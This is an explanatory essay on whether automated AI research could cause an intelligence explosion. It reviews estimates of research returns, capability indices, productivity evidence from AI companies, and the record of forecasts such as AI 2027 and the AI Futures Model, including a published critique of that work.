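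Progress may since have sped up again at one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that progress on a benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Two speedups in three years make a continuing acceleration more plausible, but two separate improvements in method could also explain them.

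The ECI is unlikely to rise to infinity. In the formula, only infinite capability produces a perfect test score, so Epoch caps test scores at 99.9 per cent. Epoch also requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent before it gives a model a rating. An AI system that scored perfectly on every test would get no rating until Epoch added harder tests.

### Is there one ability to measure?

The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in a set of 17, and still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

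Among the best models, however, the ranking can depend on the subject. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 only 164. In mathematics Astra scores 170, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 167. (The overall scores also move as Epoch adds results. By 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.)

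*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) measures four capabilities instead of one. It estimates that AI has passed every group of people tested on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and that it reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks around the summer of 2026, but that human experts still lead in fluid intelligence. Whether AI has passed human intelligence therefore depends on how one weights the four.

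The correlations don't show that these abilities will keep rising together, either. So far, developers have combined more computation, more data and better algorithms, which would improve most abilities at once. AI that does its own research might improve some abilities more than others.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues make this possibility precise by separating the narrow capability that drives the feedback loop from the broad capability that matters to the economy. If broad capability rises as A^0.05, where A is efficiency, a millionfold gain in efficiency only doubles it. But the percentage growth rate of broad capability still rises whenever that of efficiency does. For efficiency growth to accelerate without broad capability growth also accelerating, the exponent would have to fall as efficiency rises.

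For example, suppose efficiency starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A^1.1, which gives a singularity at t = 10, and let broad capability be 1 + log(A). The proportional growth rate of efficiency rises from the start, but that of broad capability falls by three-quarters before it begins to rise at t = 5.9, when efficiency has grown about 8,000-fold. Both become infinite at t = 10, because a logarithm has no maximum. If broad capability had a ceiling, only efficiency would become infinite.

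Ord gives a reason to expect such a ceiling. Much recent progress has come from training on answers that a program can check. Even with unlimited computation, this method might not produce good performance on work that is harder to check.

A mismatch could also arise within AI research. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that process's computation would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, and that AI could then solve old mathematical problems while progress in messier fields remains slow. But they also think the acceleration could spread to broader capabilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn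 from far fewer examples.

It would be hard to tell the two apart using the main measures of AI progress, because these too rely mostly on tasks with answers that a program can check. Some evidence from actual work already suggests a gap. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. A few months of data from one company cannot show how large the gap is, but they are a reason not to use a benchmark's growth rate directly in an equation for the economy.

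### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* challenges the assumption that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Several of his reasons correspond to terms in the models already described: ideas get harder to find, a shortage of one input can limit progress even when the others are plentiful, and physics limits hardware. He adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

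This last argument depends on the scale. If every doubling of computing power added 120 Elo points, a chess program's rating would rise linearly with the number of doublings, but its odds against a fixed opponent would double each time, in proportion to computing power. With fewer points per doubling, the odds would also show diminishing returns, though much milder ones than the Elo ratings.

Self-improvement depends on how much research a gain in intelligence makes possible. Suppose that intelligence rises by one point whenever efficiency doubles. If each point doubles a system's research output, output rises in proportion to efficiency, as in the standard model with its growing number of copies, and an explosion is possible. If each point adds only a fixed amount of output, the feedback is far too weak for an explosion. Thorstad's chess and weather examples don't distinguish these cases.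 By the same reasoning, exponential growth in time horizons is no evidence that intelligence is growing exponentially.

Thorstad also rejects the arguments for sustained growth. Chalmers had suggested that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this shows at most that the returns to intelligence were high at one point, not that they would stay high through many rounds of improvement.

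This objection is strong, and better measurements would not remove it, because Ord's integral test also depends on levels of ability that nobody has observed. It applies most to claims of a literal singularity, or of growth over very many orders of magnitude. A defender who predicts only a few more years of rapid acceleration needs to extrapolate much less, and can point out that the ECI trend has become steeper since 2024. But the stock of chips grew quickly throughout that period, so we cannot tell from the trend how fast AI would improve through its own research if the hardware stayed fixed.

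## Can the parameters be measured well enough to tell which future applies?

With hardware fixed and AI doing all the research, the standard model predicts an explosion if the returns to research, r, are above 1 and a slowdown if they are below 1. Most published estimates of r are above 1, but nearly all of their error ranges include 1. This makes it hard to tell which outcome to expect, because a small change in r near 1 greatly changes the future but barely affects the data available now.

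### Two curves that start out alike

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate whether p is 1 or 1.1. With p = 1, A follows the exponential e^t. With p = 1.1 it follows (1 − 0.1t)^(−10), which becomes infinite at t = 10. After one time unit the exponential has reached 2.72 and the other curve 2.87, a difference of about 5 per cent. After five units they have reached 148 and 1,024, a sevenfold difference.

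Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and at that rate one time unit is about 11 months. Telling the curves apart within 11 months would require detecting a rise of about a ninth in the percentage growth rate of efficiency, and nobody can measure it that precisely. One estimate that Tadepalli uses, based on 231 language models built between 2012 and 2023, is that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the growth rate is uncertain by a factor of three. The gap between the curves would be unmistakable after four and a half years, but by then half the time to the singularity would have passed.

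The predicted date is just as sensitive, because halving p − 1 doubles the time remaining, and p − 1 equals λ(1 − 1/r). At λ = 0.6, the singularity is 18 time units away if r is 1.1, 7 if r is 1.3, and 3.5 if r is 1.9.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers try to estimate r from past data instead of waiting for an acceleration. The simplest way is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

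In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare this simple ratio with statistical methods that allow for random shocks. One of their test cases is the open-source chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of how much less computation each version from 2013 to 2024 needed to play equally well. They estimate that r for computer chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it only a little more than one standard error below the threshold.

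Research effort is harder to measure than progress. The effort behind a chess program could include only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrower group often grows faster because it starts smaller, which lowers the estimate of r. In principle, the best measure of effort is the one that predicts progress best, but Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure did significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. This doesn't show that research is useless, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly for years, a plain trend line fits the data as well as a model that includes effort.

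Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought collects estimates for several kinds of software. For algorithms in general, it divides a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. The report advises readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) measures effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language processing. The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The table combines figures from the Forethought report with a list that Tadepalli compiled.

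| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |

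Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and it covers statistical error alone. Counting language papers leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the computer vision research that inspired a technique used in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho and Whitfill also had no yearly record of progress in the fields they studied, only an average growth rate, so they had to assume progress was constant.

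The adjustments made afterwards are as large as the statistical errors. Forethought suggests that improvements made after the main training run might double r, and that new capabilities might double it again, so its best guess is between 1 and 4. It then halves this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. These judgements are reasonable, but each one could move r across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments and arrived at a middle value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

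### From r to a speed

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would become if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. They average λ and β over the three fields and get 1.40 and 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and p is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly the current rate for training efficiency from better software alone. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite about two months after that.

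The result depends on λ as well as r, and a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, even though researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is still informative. If r stays the same but λ is lowered to 0.6, p falls to 1.17 and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of a year and a half.

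The starting speed could be too low, however, because full automation would probably make research faster immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, language models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to a researcher's working day, the hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current ones.

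### How much of the credit belongs to hardware?

The 17-month figure also assumes that no other bottleneck appears. Past researchers had a fast-growing supply of chips for experiments, and Ho and Whitfill show how much that supply could matter.

They made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. In continuously compounded terms, its staff grew by about 85 per cent a year and its computing by 130 per cent, while the efficiency of language models grew by 110 per cent. They give computing two-thirds of the weight in research effort because that is about its share of research spending. (OpenAI's 2024 budget included one billion dollars for research computing and 700 million for salaries, which puts computing's share at 59 per cent. A broader count puts it at about 75 per cent.) With that weighting, research effort grew by 115 per cent a year, and r is 0.96.

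This r describes what happens when labour and computing grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labour has the remaining third of the weight, so Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate by three. This gives 0.63 for language models, 0.42 for computer vision and 0.32 for OpenAI, all too low for an explosion. If labour had half the weight, as in Davidson and Houlden's simple model, the figure for language models would be 0.95.

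Chan's tenfold acceleration and Ho and Whitfill's slowdown thus come from the same estimates of r but different assumptions about what fixed hardware would do. If better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more *useful* experiments, there would be no reason to divide by three. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of substitution don't establish whether this would happen, so better estimates of r alone would not show which projection applies.

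### What one ECI point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues use measurements of current AI systems instead of assuming full automation. Their condition for acceleration is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency, staff and hardware for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they fit a line relating the ECI to the logarithm of training computation. Its slope is 6.5, so doubling the computation adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that doubling efficiency does the same.

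With returns of exactly 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort. That is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would require an almost twelvefold gain.

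The fourfold gain comes from one model and the 16 points from another. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high. It is also a gain in staff productivity, and staff are only one input to research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same 16 points.

Other uncertainties favour an acceleration. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising.

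The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list published figures for efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year with the same research effort, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. At 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be 18 per cent. The conclusion that AI has not yet reached a self-sustaining acceleration is plausible, but it depends on which of these growth figures one accepts.

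### How much does AI speed up research now?

AI companies have published several other measurements, but few measure research output. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI as already speeding up the company's work, but not yet able to design its own successor without people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That does not necessarily mean they made eight times as many discoveries, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would previously have bothered with.

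A comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring the parameters in the equations. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Without the starting share, we cannot tell, for example, whether it rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

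Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI progress becomes. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that, or fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold gain and suggests that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double progress. If the relation between productivity and progress is a power law, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by 30 per cent on Anthropic's estimate and by 80 per cent on Redwood's.

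One could instead look for a speed-up in the models themselves. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the release of Mythos Preview, reports Anthropic's estimates of ECI growth. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a factor of 4.28) if it changed with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the larger estimate is based on very little data. These estimates also don't separate the effect of AI's help from that of more computation or an unusually successful training run.

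METR also tested AI's contribution directly by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It compared their cost with that of human work, which was about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but after spending a few thousand dollars they had almost stopped finding more. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that extra AI labour soon loses its value once the easy improvements are gone. This is some of the best evidence available because it measures results, but it covers only one small model and one kind of task.

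### Two conditions instead of one

In Tadepalli's model, capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency each have their own return, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. People still do some of the work at every stage.

The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency here means how little computation it takes to *run* an AI system at a given performance, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Tadepalli puts the two growth rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so the return is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

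The return for capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon in its place, on the assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The formula is

k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

- g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, 1.93 a year, which means a doubling every 131 days.
- s is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more computation, 46 per cent.
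- k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. At the estimate of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that remained for people.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61.
- g_R is the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year.

Together these give a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each time cumulative research doubles, the share of work that needs people shrinks by a factor of 2.5. With σ at 0.61, this raises the most research that unlimited AI labour could achieve about elevenfold, although a doubling would be enough.

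Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their uncertainty ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. In 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the other 7 per cent neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws.

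Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The efficiency figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates: 1.17 from the falling price of running AI models, 0.99 from training language models, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The price estimate has half the weight. Leaving out the lowest estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.26. Using the lowest estimate alone would reduce it to 0.10. The return is therefore so close to 1 partly because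 of how Tadepalli combined sources that disagree.

The capability estimate is also weak, although it has more room for error. The main estimate of k uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, which reduces the return for capability to about 1.4. The model also leaves out hardware for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. But the model could also miss an explosion driven by better judgement, because it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

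### Why automated research may not follow the past

All these calculations use data from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some algorithms are valuable only with a lot of computation. In a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which supplied Tadepalli's lowest estimate, improvements in language models between 2012 and 2023 made training 6,930 times as efficient. Improvements that depend on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, and the rest for a factor of only 2.6.

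Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme example, in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where T is training computation. If A and T both double each year, capability quadruples, and half of its growth seems to come from better algorithms. But if T stops growing, capability soon stops growing too, however much the algorithms improve. An r estimated from the earlier years would therefore be far higher than the r that applies during a software intelligence explosion.

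They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers *because* companies kept buying larger computers. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the hardware they had. Nobody can tell from historical data how many such algorithms there are to find.

Another reason for doubt is that economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which research effort grows by only a few per cent a year. With λ at 0.6, it implies that a workforce a million times as large would complete a year's research in a little over two hours, less time than many single experiments take. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They describe an alternative model by Philip Trammell in which the current quality of software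 limits what additional researchers can achieve at once. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

Other errors could make past estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the main training run, although developers have also gained a great deal from later training and from tools that help models use their abilities. Estimates that measure effort by a company's own staff and chips leave out university research, which companies also draw on and has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. Nobody knows whether these errors outweigh the ones in the other direction, so the uncertainty about r for automated research is wider than any published interval.

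### What AI companies would have to publish

The companies already have much of the missing information. To measure efficiency growth, outside researchers need to know how much computation went into training models released since 2024. To measure research effort, they need to know how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each part has grown. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form, along with the fraction of research contributions that come from AI.

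Records of past spending would still not show what happens when AI labour grows and hardware does not. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, using AI in place of people because it is cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they make such choices with real budgets.

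A randomised trial could also test the threshold of 15 per cent per ECI point. A company could give some teams its newest model and others a model one point lower, then compare their research output. If output varied by about 50 per cent between teams for other reasons, the trial would need roughly 170 teams in each group for a good chance of detecting a 15 per cent difference. With models four points apart, about a dozen teams in each group would be enough. Agreeing on a measure of research output would be harder, because an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. Checking this can take a training run as big as those for the most advanced models, which very few organisations can afford.

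## How have forecasts made with such models fared?

To turn equations into a forecast, a researcher chooses a value for every parameter, starts from today's data, and has a computer advance the equations in small steps until the simulation reaches a milestone, such as AI that can do all the coding at an AI company. Each run gives one date, but most parameters are uncertain, so the researcher gives each a range, draws thousands of random combinations of values, and runs the simulation on each. The headline forecast is usually the median, the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

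The spread of dates across a model's runs reflects uncertainty about its parameters but not mistakes in its equations, because every run uses the same equations. In the best-known forecast of this kind, later corrections to the equations changed the forecasters' views more than new data did.

### From computing power to automated research

Davidson built an early simulator of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A training run with ten times the computation and software twice as efficient has twenty times the effective compute.

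Davidson first uses the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything a person can. He splits research on software and hardware into many tasks, which AI takes over gradually as effective compute rises. At each step of the simulation, the automated share of tasks and the computing available for experiments and for running AI determine the total research effort. An equation of Jones's type converts this effort into more efficient software, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks. Epoch AI programmed the model and put a version online, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

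Davidson was mainly interested in how fast AI would advance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

With Davidson's preferred parameters, AGI arrived in 2040. Computing and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that newer data move his model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same equations thus gave dates about a decade apart within three years. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also combines a training requirement based on the brain with automated research, and its median parameters put AGI in 2034. Neither model's creators claim that it describes well what happens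 after AI takes over all the research, which is when an explosion would occur.

### The models behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about AI taking over AI research, with several quantitative appendices. One appendix, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

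The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Each run of the simulation goes through the following steps:

- It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- The horizon doubles, at first every 4.5 months (with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 months).
- In 45 per cent of Lifland's runs every doubling takes equally long, in 45 per cent each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and in the rest each takes 10 per cent more.
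- The horizon grows until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's middle estimate for this was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was six weeks.
- The simulation adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released.
- It then shortens the whole period, because AI speeds up research along the way.

The more complicated method starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds an estimated time for each remaining difficulty, such as handling very large programs or working without a test that shows whether the code is right. Lifland's median was 2027 with the simpler method and 2028 with the more complicated one. His overall judgement, which also allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030.

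A separate takeoff model covered the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then simulated how much AI would shorten that time. With the median parameters, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the model reaches a singularity after a little more than three times the length of the first doubling.

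### A curve that fixes its own date

The best-known criticism came from a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, wrote out the formula for the accelerating curve, which Lifland and Jurkovic had described only in words. If T0 is the length of the first doubling and each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction α, the horizon is

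H(t) = H0·(1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

When α is 0.1, the exponent is −6.58, which gives hyperbolic growth and corresponds to a p of about 1.15 in the power law. The horizon becomes infinite at t = T0/α, 45 months after the start, or around the end of 2028. This date does not depend on the starting horizon H0.

The milestone's date hardly depends on it either. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, and the curve completes them in 37 months. Suppose instead that the AI of 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, which are 60 billion times shorter. The curve would then need 52 doublings, but it would finish them only eight months later. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years. titotal reports that a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the real simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still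 the middle of 2026. (The median moved to 2035, since many runs use the other curves.)

A forecast can reasonably be insensitive to its starting point if there is strong evidence for the rate of acceleration, but Lifland and Jurkovic had little. They pointed to METR's finding that the horizon had recently doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven, and suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one day to two. Neither argument establishes a rate of 10 per cent, yet the original simulation used exactly that rate in every accelerating run.

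titotal then fitted two accelerating curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but one made the horizon infinite by 2030 and the other put it at a few months. The formula for AI's contribution to research had a different problem. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic believed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent. In the method based on RE-Bench, the simulation never used the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to the benchmark's scores. They had entered the dates by hand.

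*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This objection is fair for a model meant to include influences that were weak in the past. But it is not a good defense of the accelerating curve, which was supposed to describe the horizon *before* any extra help from AI.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave titotal a 500-dollar reward and promised to fix most of the mistakes. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and said that their forecast was "unfortunately" the best in the world. At first they expected the corrections to have little effect on their median, but they later amended their reply to say that the effect might be significant.

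Before the critique appeared, Lifland had finished a May 2025 revision that let α vary and moved the medians to 2029 and 2030. After the critique, Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew an argument for acceleration because titotal had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion. They also reported a programming error that by itself had moved the median about nine months earlier. In one example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made progress 1.87 times as fast, but the program used 3.06.

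### A longer forecast from better equations

The AI Futures Project replaced both AI 2027 models at the end of December 2025. The new model uses one set of equations to cover three stages. The first stage estimates when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the second, AI improves its "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it equals the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

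The last stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project reports that, with Lifland's median parameters, taste improves too slowly. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. These figures exclude hardware growth, which the full model includes and which can make progress fast even without a singularity.

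In a like-for-like comparison, the new model predicted the superhuman coder for December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two years of this five-year difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point. New parameter values, slower growth in hardware and staff, and the need for hardware to run experiments each added about one year.

Part of the two-year correction concerned whether ideas get harder to find, the central question of the economic models. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, this means setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. The forecasters wrote that they had not realised they were making this assumption. Sampling from parameter ranges could not have revealed it, because β was not among the parameters.

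In April 2025, Lifland added more than a year to the model's date to allow for unknown mistakes, and he considers that adjustment a success. He did the same in December, setting his own median for the automated coder at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030. His 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to 2085.

### Back towards earlier dates

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates the other way. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because of newer measurements from METR. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based that change on his judgement of what the benchmark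 means rather than on a measurement that required it.

| Forecast | Milestone | Model's median | Lifland's own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 | 2030 |
| May 2025 | superhuman coder | 2029 or 2030 | not given |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2030 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | not given | mid-2030 |

Uncertainty about the required horizon was one reason for the next revision. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the three parameters in the simple version of the second method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must then rise from 1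 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and the methods share one model of how fast effective compute will grow. Lifland had also seen the simple version's results before choosing some of his parameters for the full one.

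The same revision accounts for the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them harder to check, since a late milestone could mean either that the model was wrong or that governments or companies slowed development. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging as the predicted dates drew nearer, which Lifland agreed was "somewhat concerning". They use the same equations and see the same data, so their forecasts differ because of parameters that the evidence has not settled.

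### The record so far

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, averaged over several kinds of prediction. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about 20 billion dollars a year, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was only 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 against a prediction of 85. The effect of AI on research speed was also behind, mainly because the forecasters now think they overestimated it at the start. The mean over individual predictions, rather than categories, is 75 per cent, and the median is 84.

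The time horizon is the most important measure in the timelines model, and the accuracy of the forecast for it depends on which prediction one uses. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's widely shared graph, which contained an error. By the later 2026 revision, the group's estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent.

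In a larger test, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, answered a forecasting survey around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
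| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
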